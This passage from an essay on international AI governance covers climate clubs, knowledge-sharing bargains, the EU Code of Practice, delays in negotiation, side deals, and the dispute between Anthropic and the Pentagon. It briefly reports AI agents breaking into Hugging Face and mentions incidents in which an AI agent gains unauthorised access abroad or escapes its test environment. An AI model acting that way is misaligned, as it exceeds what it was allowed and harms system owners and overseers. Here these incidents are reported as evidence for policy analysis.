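In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to supply the incentive to join that the Kyoto Protocol lacked. Members would adopt a common minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not vary with the emissions from making each product, because its purpose was to make staying outside expensive and a single rate is much easier to administer. In Nordhaus's simulations, tariffs of a few per cent brought most regions into a club with a modest carbon price. The tariffs worked much less well when the carbon price was high, because joining then cost more than paying the tariff.

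The main objection to such tariffs is that they conflict with existing trade law and that outsiders may retaliate. In the six-developer example, if the five members impose a charge of 7 on the outsider, its payoff falls from 20 to 13 and joining becomes worthwhile. But if the outsider retaliates and reduces each member's payoff from 10 to 7, the members could get back to 10 by dropping the charge. The outcome then depends on who gives in first. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but countries that expected to pay the tariffs would have little reason to agree.

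The same objection would apply more strongly to an AI club if the outsider controlled something the members needed. For example, European states that restricted American AI services would be acting against the country whose companies design most AI chips.

### Offering knowledge, computing power or market access

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain between two states in a technology race. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. This resembles the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

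Sharing knowledge with the laggard can keep it out of the race where paying it would fail, because shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. A laggard that is paid all at once can take the money and keep racing. If the payment comes in instalments, the leader will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. In two extensions of the model, the knowledge-sharing bargain can hold even when one side cannot fully observe whether the other is complying.

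Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal. Anyone designing an agreement around this bargain may therefore have to act before one developer or country pulls too far ahead.

The bargain works because the shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to compete. Sharing only safety knowledge, such as methods for testing a model or isolating it, would give the laggard less help in building dangerous systems. But if that knowledge did nothing for capability, it would be a club benefit that would not make the bargain self-enforcing. The nuclear precedent carries the opposite risk, since critics believe that civilian assistance helped to spread weapons technology. Stafford and Trager reply that about 40 countries could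 build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though they acknowledge that other factors, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies, contributed.

Another possible benefit is computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Members would gather their advanced chips in monitored data centres. In return, they could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. The founders, which the team expects to include the United States and China, would pay for much of the early monitoring so that small countries could join more cheaply later.

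Outsiders would lose access to the supervised chips and to the equipment for making their own, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. This threat is more credible than many others because the supply chain depends on so few companies. The MIRI team notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all AI processors. An outsider's existing chips would wear out and become obsolete.

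The plan depends on the countries that would do the most damage by staying out. If the United States or China doesn't join, the coalition no longer controls the supply of chips, and the country outside can build a rival club. The MIRI team concedes that the agreement will become harder to enforce the longer states wait, because algorithms and hardware will improve. The team's historical examples are mixed. One is the sanctions on North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. This case shows that a country can suffer severely for staying outside, but that a determined government may accept the harm.

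In 2023, Trager and several co-authors proposed using market access instead. An international organisation would set standards for overseeing civilian AI and certify jurisdictions that met them. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised AI hardware to those jurisdictions. Civil aviation offers a precedent, since a country can refuse flights by airlines from states with inadequate safety oversight.

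If certification applies to jurisdictions instead of companies, a state that joins can bind all its developers by law, including those that would never have signed a private accord. Developers in uncertified states would also have a reason to lobby their governments for stricter rules, since without them they would lose customers abroad. But governments want their own developers to succeed, so a state might write good rules and enforce them weakly. Certifiers would therefore have to judge a state's enforcement as well as its laws. Tracing AI through supply chains could be even harder, because a product may show no sign that a foreign model was used to design it.

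### The EU Code of Practice as a test case

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers evidence on how developers respond to incentives to join. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act whether they sign or not. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

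The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not listed.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. According to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act." Meta refused even though the Commission had already made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports. This does not settle whether Meta was a holdout or an objector,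 because an opt-out would not have satisfied a company that objected to every chapter. Kaplan also said that Europe was on the wrong path, which suggests that he wanted the rules changed for everyone, though a holdout could have said the same.

Meta could gain only a limited amount by refusing to sign, because it still has to obey the Act. According to its guidelines (European Commission, 2025), the Commission will focus on whether signatories are following the Code. Companies that do not sign have to report how they comply by other means, and the Commission expects them to explain why those means are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. When setting a fine, the Commission may treat commitments carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor.

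In the six-developer example, a law of this kind removes most of the reason to hold out. A non-signatory that complies by other means pays the same 10 as the members and has extra paperwork. It does better than the members only if regulators accept an alternative that is cheaper than the Code. If the Commission uses the Code as its benchmark, as MLex says it intends to, a much weaker alternative will be difficult to defend.

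A non-signatory could also skip the precaution and hope that nobody notices. It would then get 20 minus the expected fine, compared with 14 for complying. If the fine is worth 30 units, the chance of paying it has to be above one in five to deter the developer. The actual maximum fine under the Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. A developer can avoid both the precaution and these penalties by not offering its models in the EU, so the value of the European market limits how much the EU can require.

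xAI's partial signature shows what a designer gains and loses by dividing an agreement into parts. The European Commission withdraws the advantages of signing only for the chapters a company leaves out, so xAI must demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. For someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risks, this is a good result, as a dispute over copyright did not keep xAI out of the safety chapter. But a developer that disliked the safety chapter could have made the opposite choice, and for a safety agreement that would have defeated the purpose. The safety terms are the part a designer should be least willing to make optional.

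The Commission could not impose fines under these rules until 2 August 2026. Most of the leading developers had signed a year earlier, so the prospect of enforcement, the lighter paperwork or a wish for good relations with the regulator must have been enough to persuade them. The list of signatories does not show which of these motives mattered. It also does not show that the companies accepted costs they would otherwise have avoided, since the Act imposed similar duties on all of them.

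The Commission began to use its powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information, which it dates to 29 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the date as 24 August. One set concerned safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Some requests went to Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which stressed in October that a request does not establish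 a breach.

Some companies drew formal scrutiny by staying away from the regulator, as the guidelines had suggested they might. But the Commission has not published the recipients' names, so outsiders cannot compare how it treats signatories and non-signatories. Mätzler wrote in December that the requests show the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If the AI Office can check this, a non-signatory has little room to do less than its competitors.

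The AI Office has modest capacity to check compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in July that the office had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a company can lawfully delay compliance for those products.

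The EU also faces the kind of retaliation that critics of climate clubs expect. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A developer deciding whether to stay outside the Code has to estimate how likely the Commission is to impose a large fine on an American company despite such threats, with no earlier decision against a non-signatory to go by.

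## Negotiating when some parties gain from delay

The European Union could set a date after which every provider had to obey the AI Act, whether or not it had signed the Code. States negotiating with one another usually have no higher authority that can impose such a deadline, so the talks last until every necessary party accepts a text. A party that profits while the talks continue, or hopes for better terms, can prolong them for years.

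### Why patient parties hold out longer

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that in most attempts at cooperation, the parties first have to choose among several possible agreements, which they rank differently, and then have to keep the one they chose. Patient parties are more likely to keep an agreement, as in the repeated game between the six developers, but they find it harder to reach one, because a party that expects to live with the terms for decades has more to gain by holding out for better ones.

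Suppose two states could gain a total of 100 units a year from an AI safety agreement. One version gives the first state 70 and the second 30, and the other version reverses the shares. Neither state gains anything until one yields, meaning it accepts the smaller share. Both discount the future at a rate *r*.

A state that yields now earns 30 a year from now on, so waiting costs it 30 a year. If the other state yields first, it gets 70 a year instead of 30, and an extra 40 a year forever is worth 40/*r*. Let λ be the rate at which the other state yields. Waiting is exactly as good as yielding when

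λ × 40/*r* = 30, or λ = *r* × 30/40.

In every equilibrium with a delay, both states yield at the rate λ. If the other state were more likely to yield than this, a state would do better to wait, and if it were less likely, a state would do better to give in immediately. Since either state can end the contest, the expected delay is 1/(2λ).

| Discount rate | Rate at which each state yields | Expected delay | Chance of no agreement after five years |
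|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% a year | 6.7 years | 47% |
| 5% | 3.75% a year | 13.3 years | 69% |

On average, each state ends up no better off than if it had taken the smaller share on the first day. Together they lose 40% of what an immediate agreement would have been worth, at both discount rates. The more patient states therefore don't regard their longer delay as a greater loss, but people outside the talks have reason to, because they live with the danger for twice as long.

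Delay hurts both sides in Fearon's model. In AI, however, a state may profit during the talks from models that the agreement would hold back. If one of the two states earns 20 a year without an agreement, the expected delay at a 10% discount rate rises from 6.7 years to 10. If it earns more than 30, it never has a reason to accept the smaller share.

Parties agree sooner when they lose more by waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, each side loses five times the amount in dispute for every year of delay. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63% of the time. In another version of the model, neither side knows how much the other loses by waiting. The side that loses less holds out longer, so holding out becomes a way to prove that one can bear the delay.

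These numbers apply only when there are exactly two possible deals. States can usually propose something in between, such as 50 each, and Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory then gives no clear answer about delay. The contest also has equilibria in which one side yields immediately. Talks can also be slow for reasons other than holding out, such as technical complexity, scientific disagreement, or the time a government needs to win support at home.

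### How consensus rules give each party a veto

The problem gets worse when a text needs the consent of many parties. If 65 states each have a 99% chance of accepting a draft, independently of one another, the chance that all of them accept it is about 52%. A state that prefers the existing situation can block the draft on its own.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and needs consensus even for its yearly programme of work. It last negotiated a treaty, the ban on nuclear tests, in 1996. For years afterwards its members could not agree on which subjects to take up together. In 2009 they adopted a programme that included talks on ending the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Pakistan then blocked the talks from starting. It objected that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger stockpile, and it wanted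 existing stocks covered too.

Pakistan made the same complaint throughout and said what change it wanted, as a sincere objector would. But it also kept producing fissile material while the talks were blocked, so it gained from the delay whether or not delay was its aim.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, which was by then about 200 pages long. American officials argued that it would do little to expose cheating and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The negotiators worked by consensus, and the other states did not continue without the United States. More than twenty years later, the convention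 still had no inspection system.

The American refusal had the same effect as a successful stall, but the United States was not trying to prolong the talks. It said that redrafting would not solve the problem, and later that year it tried to end the group's mandate.

### What governments have agreed on AI

In Fearon's account, states have little reason to fight over the terms of an agreement if they doubt that anyone could monitor it, because they don't expect it to be kept. He expects them instead to discuss how monitoring might work, sign vague texts for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The international AI summits have mostly produced vague texts.

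| Summit | What governments agreed | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks | China did not join a separate plan for governments to test new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
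| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, endorsed "inclusive and sustainable" AI | The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a set of voluntary initiatives | The United States signed, but its delegation rejected global governance of AI |

Bletchley had the most tangible results. The United Kingdom and the United States set up testing institutes, and an international group of scientists began publishing reports on the risks. In Seoul, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments, and ministers promised to work on shared thresholds. But the Paris statement did not contain those thresholds.

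The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had nearly opposite reasons. The British government thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. An amendment that satisfied one government would probably have made the text less acceptable to the other.

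In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, both limited to non-military uses and without the power to make rules. It adopted the resolution without a vote, but American officials soon said they rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members and lost 117 to 2. The dialogue's first meeting was due in Geneva that July. In September, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI. President Trump rejected international cooperation on AI in his address to the General Assembly the same month, according to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026).

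Trump was nevertheless willing to talk to China. Before Trump's September summit with President Xi Jinping, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington was proposing an AI dialogue, a channel for communicating about incidents, and further meetings. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two sides had agreed to a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government accepted limits on development. Xi stressed that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control. Trump, according to The Indian Express, wanted to leave development largely as it was and rely on the Department of Justice to rein in companies if necessary.

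The third report of AI100, a Stanford University study that recruits a panel of experts every five years to assess AI and its effects, concludes that AI governance is fragmented and that states have little consensus on its direction. This is one of the report's twelve main conclusions, as listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. The report appeared on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

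Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) relays an account of the panel's findings in the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri. According to Yomiuri, the panel found that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress, that the resulting declarations had no legal force, and that discussion had moved from safety to economic benefits. The panel criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and argued that workable rules depend on cooperation between the two.

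"No progress" is too severe overall, because the testing institutes do evaluate developers' models. It is fair about restraint, since none of the summit declarations obliges a state to hold a developer back. Stalling is unlikely to be the main cause, because it matters most when the parties would otherwise reach a deal, and there is little sign that these governments were close to a binding one. Either they doubted that anyone could enforce it, as Fearon would predict, or the most powerful of them did not want it.

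### The case against safety treaties

A government can refuse a treaty because it thinks the treaty would make the world more dangerous. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, make this case for the United States. They argue that limits on AI would make the country lose a lead that protects it and its allies, and that the limits would be hard to define because people disagree, even within one country, about what counts as "safe" or "aligned" AI. They also complain that many earlier efforts, and a recent convention on AI and human rights that the Biden administration signed, offer broad principles but little indication of how to apply them.

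McBride and Thierer's strongest argument is that compliance with an AI agreement would be hard to verify. Nuclear weapons need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, so inspectors know what to look for. To check an AI developer, inspectors would probably need deep access to its models, data and code, and McBride and Thierer think competing states and companies are very unlikely to grant it. They expect authoritarian governments to ignore the rules and use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead.

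The United States made a similar argument about inspections in 2001. That argument is a good reason not to sign a binding limit that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to reject an agreement that takes effect only once the parties have tested a way to check it. The claim that such agreements will never bind illiberal states also goes too far. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. But missiles are much easier to count than training runs, so this precedent is stronger evidence against the claim about illiberal states than against the argument about access.

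McBride and Thierer also relied on research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new threats from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They wrote this about eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in makes it harder to dismiss dangerous AI behaviour as hypothetical, although it involved no such weapons. It doesn't help solve the problem of verification, and someone who takes the danger seriously can still believe that a bad treaty would increase it.

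### Telling an objector from a staller

A leading state that believes all this also gains from delay, so gaining from delay is not evidence that a state is insincere. Its conduct over time is more informative. A sincere objector can usually describe a text it would sign, or say openly that there isn't one. It should also be willing to take steps that don't require it to drop its objection. For example, a government that doubts verification can still help to develop verification methods. A staller finds new complaints, as a holdout does, and also tends to oppose even preparatory work that would bring a decision closer.

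Parties can also use vagueness as a tactic. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers resist precise triggers for action partly because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. But ambiguity can harm everyone. Mengesha cites climate-game experiments in which players had to invest together to avoid a disaster. When players were unsure where the threshold for disaster lay, investment collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. A party that keeps talks on risk thresholds vague may therefore both delay the agreement and weaken the others' willingness to act.

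Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, governments and cloud providers would file in advance what they would do in specified scenarios. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. A negotiator could similarly ask each party to give a neutral chair its conditions for signing before the bargaining starts. A party that wants to delay could still file impossible conditions, but it would find it harder to present a new objection as one it had always held.

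In most known cases, governments that held back on AI did so in public. There may have been more stalling than these cases show, because outsiders rarely see who asked for another working group or deleted a precise term from a draft.

### Ways to limit the gain from delay

*Majority voting* removes the veto over a text, but it can't make a state join. India blocked consensus on the nuclear test ban at the Conference on Disarmament in 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can take effect only after 44 named states, including India, ratify it, so India could still block it at ratification. Three decades later, the treaty was still not in force.

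Voting is more useful for decisions that members have agreed in advance to accept. Under the Montreal Protocol, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls, and the change binds every member. In practice, members have settled these changes by consensus, but a state that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain by holding out. Members of an AI agreement could update tests and technical thresholds the same way. Otherwise, each new generation of models would give states another opportunity to stall. However, a state that fears being outvoted may not join.

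A deadline helps if missing it leads to something the delaying party dislikes. The EU's AI Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if an adequate Code of Practice was not ready by 2 August 2025, so developers could not avoid regulation by prolonging the drafting. Negotiators of the biological weapons protocol aimed to finish by a conference in November 2001, but that deadline put no pressure on the United States, which preferred to have no protocol.

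A shorter agreement also reduces what a state can gain by holding out. In the two-state example with a 10% discount rate, if the benefits ended after five years, each state would yield at an initial rate of about 19% a year instead of 7.5%, and the rate would rise as the end approached. This advantage disappears if both states expect to renew the same terms indefinitely, because they will bargain as if the first agreement were permanent. If they do not expect to renew it, they have less to lose by cheating near the end.

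*Starting with a small group* leaves fewer parties able to block the text. In July 1963, after years of wider talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a nuclear test ban treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests everywhere except underground, where the three had been unable to agree on inspections. They then opened the treaty to other states, and more than a hundred signed, although France and China refused.

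Their treaty mattered because the founders carried out most of the world's nuclear tests. An equally small group of states without frontier developers could agree just as quickly but would restrain almost nobody. In December 2026, The National reported that the British government wanted to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing" on AI. The United Kingdom has an established testing institute and can bring governments together, but it cannot match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers. The coalition's value will depend on whether it attracts states that control computing power or developers.

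Outsiders can free-ride on even the right small group, as in Barrett's model, so the group needs club benefits or some other way to attract members later. Its founders should also avoid terms that the most important outsiders could never accept. A state that had no part in writing the agreement will find it easier to object, perhaps with good reason.

*Narrowing the subject* leaves less to fight over. If the two possible deals split the gains 55/45 instead of 70/30, the expected delay at a 10% discount rate falls from 6.7 years to 1.1. The Indian Express calls incident notification the most feasible subject for the United States and China. Both want to keep an accident, or an attack blamed on the wrong country, from becoming a crisis, and notification doesn't require either to slow its developers. If the July attack had hit a Chinese government network, the five days before OpenAI named its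 own models as the source could have been dangerous.

Nuclear safety offers an encouraging precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states agreed on a convention requiring early notification of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and it was in force by the end of October. Mengesha points to two other useful models. The International Health Regulations set time limits for reporting possible international emergencies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so that governments don't have to argue about what the words mean during a crisis.

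AI incidents are harder to classify. A model might escape its test environment without causing damage, or a cyberattack might disable a biological laboratory's safety systems. A state may also keep quiet about an incident that would reveal a secret military system. The parties would have to agree on which incidents to report and how soon, and a party that gains from delay could prolong that discussion too. Negotiators could start with a short list of clear cases, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a system in another country, and leave the harder ones for later.

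The same column suggests two more subjects: shared methods for testing models, and identity checks on people who use the most capable models for cyber work. Shared methods would help the parties define a reportable incident without obliging either side to regulate. Identity checks would be harder to agree on, because they achieve little if anyone can download an equally capable model and run it without supervision.

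## Preventing side deals that undercut the agreement

Once the parties have agreed on a text, anyone who dislikes it can offer one of them a side deal to undercut it. A customer, a government or an outside rival might offer a contract, an export licence or a political favour. The party that accepts may have no objection to the agreement.

### What it costs to buy a participant

With the precaution that protects nobody unless all six developers adopt it, each developer gains 14 if all comply and nothing if the agreement collapses. A payment just above 14 is therefore enough to make one drop out. The other five then lose 14 each, or 70 in total. If the developer drops out secretly, the others also keep spending 10 each on a precaution that no longer works, raising their total loss to 120.

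A buyer that would gain 20 from the agreement's collapse will pay one developer to cause it, because the buyer only has to cover that developer's loss of 14, not the 84 that all six developers lose together. A threat to withdraw business worth more than 14 to that developer works the same way.

The price can also fall far below 14. If a developer expects another to sell, it expects to gain nothing from the agreement and will accept almost any offer.

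In *Contracting with Externalities* (1999), the economist Ilya Segal developed a general theory of such bargains, in which one party offers separate contracts to several others and each contract also affects people who did not sign it. If the contracts hurt those who refuse, the party making the offers tends to sign too many of them, because each new contract leaves the others with less to gain by refusing. One of Segal's examples is a monopolist that pays its customers not to buy from a competitor. If enough of them sign, the competitor may never enter the market, and the customers who refused also pay monopoly prices.

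Secret offers create another problem. In another of Segal's examples, a manufacturer supplies two competing firms. Once the first firm has bought its stock, the manufacturer and the second firm gain by agreeing on a larger order than planned, because the first firm bears part of the loss from lower prices. Similarly, a government could persuade one developer to accept strict safety terms and then grant looser terms to its competitor.

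A spare member makes an agreement harder to destroy only if something keeps every member in. Suppose the precaution works as long as any five of the six developers adopt it. A buyer then has to persuade two developers to leave, and if each knows about the other's offer, each will want more than 14. But a developer that leaves on its own keeps protection worth 24 and saves its cost of 10, so one may leave without being paid, and the buyer then needs only one more. One way to keep all six in is a penalty of 11 for leaving that remains payable even if the agreement collapses.

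| Agreement | Developers to buy | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| All six needed, no penalty | 1 | Just over 14 |
| All six needed, penalty of 11 | 1 | Just over 25 |
| Any five suffice, penalty of 11, the two sellers know about each other | 2 | Just over 50 |
| Any five suffice, penalty of 11, each seller thinks it is the only one | 2 | Just over 2 |

In the last case, each seller believes the other five will keep complying. It expects protection worth 24 and a penalty of 11, for a net of 13, which is only 1 less than it gets by complying. Two small payments are then enough to destroy the agreement, and both sellers regret the deal.

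### What Russia got for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including developed countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, rejected the treaty in 2001. Russia had 17%, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The other developed countries could reach 47% at most, so without the United States, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

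Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can each demand a separate agreement with an applicant. The EU wanted Russia to ratify Kyoto while also insisting that it raise domestic energy prices to world levels, as DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004) reported. Some people openly discussed a trade. Down To Earth's *Kyoto salvation via WTO?* reported that Günter Verheugen, an EU commissioner, saw signs of a "political link" between the two negotiations. An April 2004 Carnegie Endowment commentary called the protocol a "big, valuable card" that Russia could use to win concessions on energy.

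On 21 May 2004, the EU signed an agreement backing Russia's entry to the WTO. The EU dropped its demand for world-level energy prices, and Russia agreed to raise the price of gas for its industrial users from $28 per 1,000 cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by 2010, according to Frontline's *A new beginning* (2004). President Vladimir Putin said the same day that the EU had met Russia halfway and that this "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol". That October, Russia's lower house approved ratification by 334 votes to 73 and its upper house by 139 to 1, according to RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support*. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

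These events are well documented, but the exchange is an inference. Putin denied that Russia had packaged the two issues together. RFE/RL quotes Russian analyst Boris Makarenko as claiming that the two sides agreed in advance to trade ratification for easier energy terms, but neither government announced such a bargain. The sequence of events and Putin's remark make some connection very likely. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto protocol*, conclude that Putin delayed ratification partly to secure concessions in other negotiations. They also think he wanted clearer evidence of what Russia would gain from the treaty, and that he ratified partly to improve Russia's international image.

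If there was a side deal, it saved the treaty. But someone who wanted to block Kyoto could have done so by making Russia a better offer to stay out. Russia probably needed only a modest inducement to ratify because it had little to lose. Its emissions had fallen along with its economy since 1990, and it could hope to sell its surplus allowances.

The EU's concession also failed to secure lasting restraint from Russia, which refused to take on a new emissions target when the protocol's second period began in 2013. Russia had joined the WTO in 2012, so the EU could no longer use membership to persuade it.

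### When a separate deal helps

Suppose the precaution still requires all six developers, but it costs one of them 30 units instead of 10. That developer loses 6 by complying, so it refuses and nobody is protected. If the other five each pay it 2, it gains 4 by complying, and they still gain 12 each. The fund that paid poorer countries' extra costs under the Montreal Protocol worked on this principle.

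A side payment helps the agreement if it rewards compliance, and undermines it if it rewards a breach or is large enough to make one worthwhile. The paying parties should spread helpful payments over the life of the agreement, so that they can stop paying if the recipient stops complying. They also need some evidence of the recipient's cost of complying, because every member has a reason to exaggerate its cost to get a larger payment.

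### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add language permitting "any lawful use" to the department's AI contracts. Anthropic would not let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no plans for either, but it maintained that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do.

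On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for the Defense Department's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

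Critics objected that the contract allowed all lawful uses, so its limits might add little to existing law. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as largely for show, though he later apologised for the memo's tone. Altman admitted OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and within days the company added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models to spy on Americans.

Courts have since reached different conclusions on two related designations. A federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different rule by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not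 matter. It thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

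OpenAI and Anthropic had no joint agreement on military use, so OpenAI's contract was not a side deal. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, but that did not commit the company to turning down a customer. It is also disputed whether OpenAI accepted weaker limits than Anthropic wanted or obtained similar ones by other means.

If the developers had made such an agreement, the Defense Department could have tried to break it in the same way, by giving a contract to the first developer to yield and excluding the one that refused. The designation bars Anthropic's products from the department's work, including work by other contractors, so refusing can cost a company much more than one contract. Developers that want to jointly refuse a powerful customer's demands would therefore need a way to share the losses of any member the customer punishes.

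### Chip sales and the supply-chain declaration

In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to license sales of certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. By September 2026, the United States and China were discussing AI safety. In November, they were still working out how to warn each other about serious incidents, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

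These export permissions were bargains between a government and companies, but they did not undercut a safety agreement, because neither country had accepted a limit on AI development. In a coalition that depended on keeping chips scarce, such as the one the MIRI team proposes, they would clearly be side deals. A member that took a quarter of the revenue from each sale would profit by weakening a restriction the others relied on. The members might still jointly offer a country chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them, but that offer belongs in the main agreement, where every member can judge it.

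Officials in a government may also disagree about such sales. In November, Trump ordered his third crackdown of the year on illegal transfers of Nvidia chips to China, and Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, opposed it. A promise from a head of government may therefore do little to prevent a sale if a department can still license it.

On 15 November, a group of governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to set up five working groups. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, counted nine signatories, but VOA and Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) both list ten: the United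 States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

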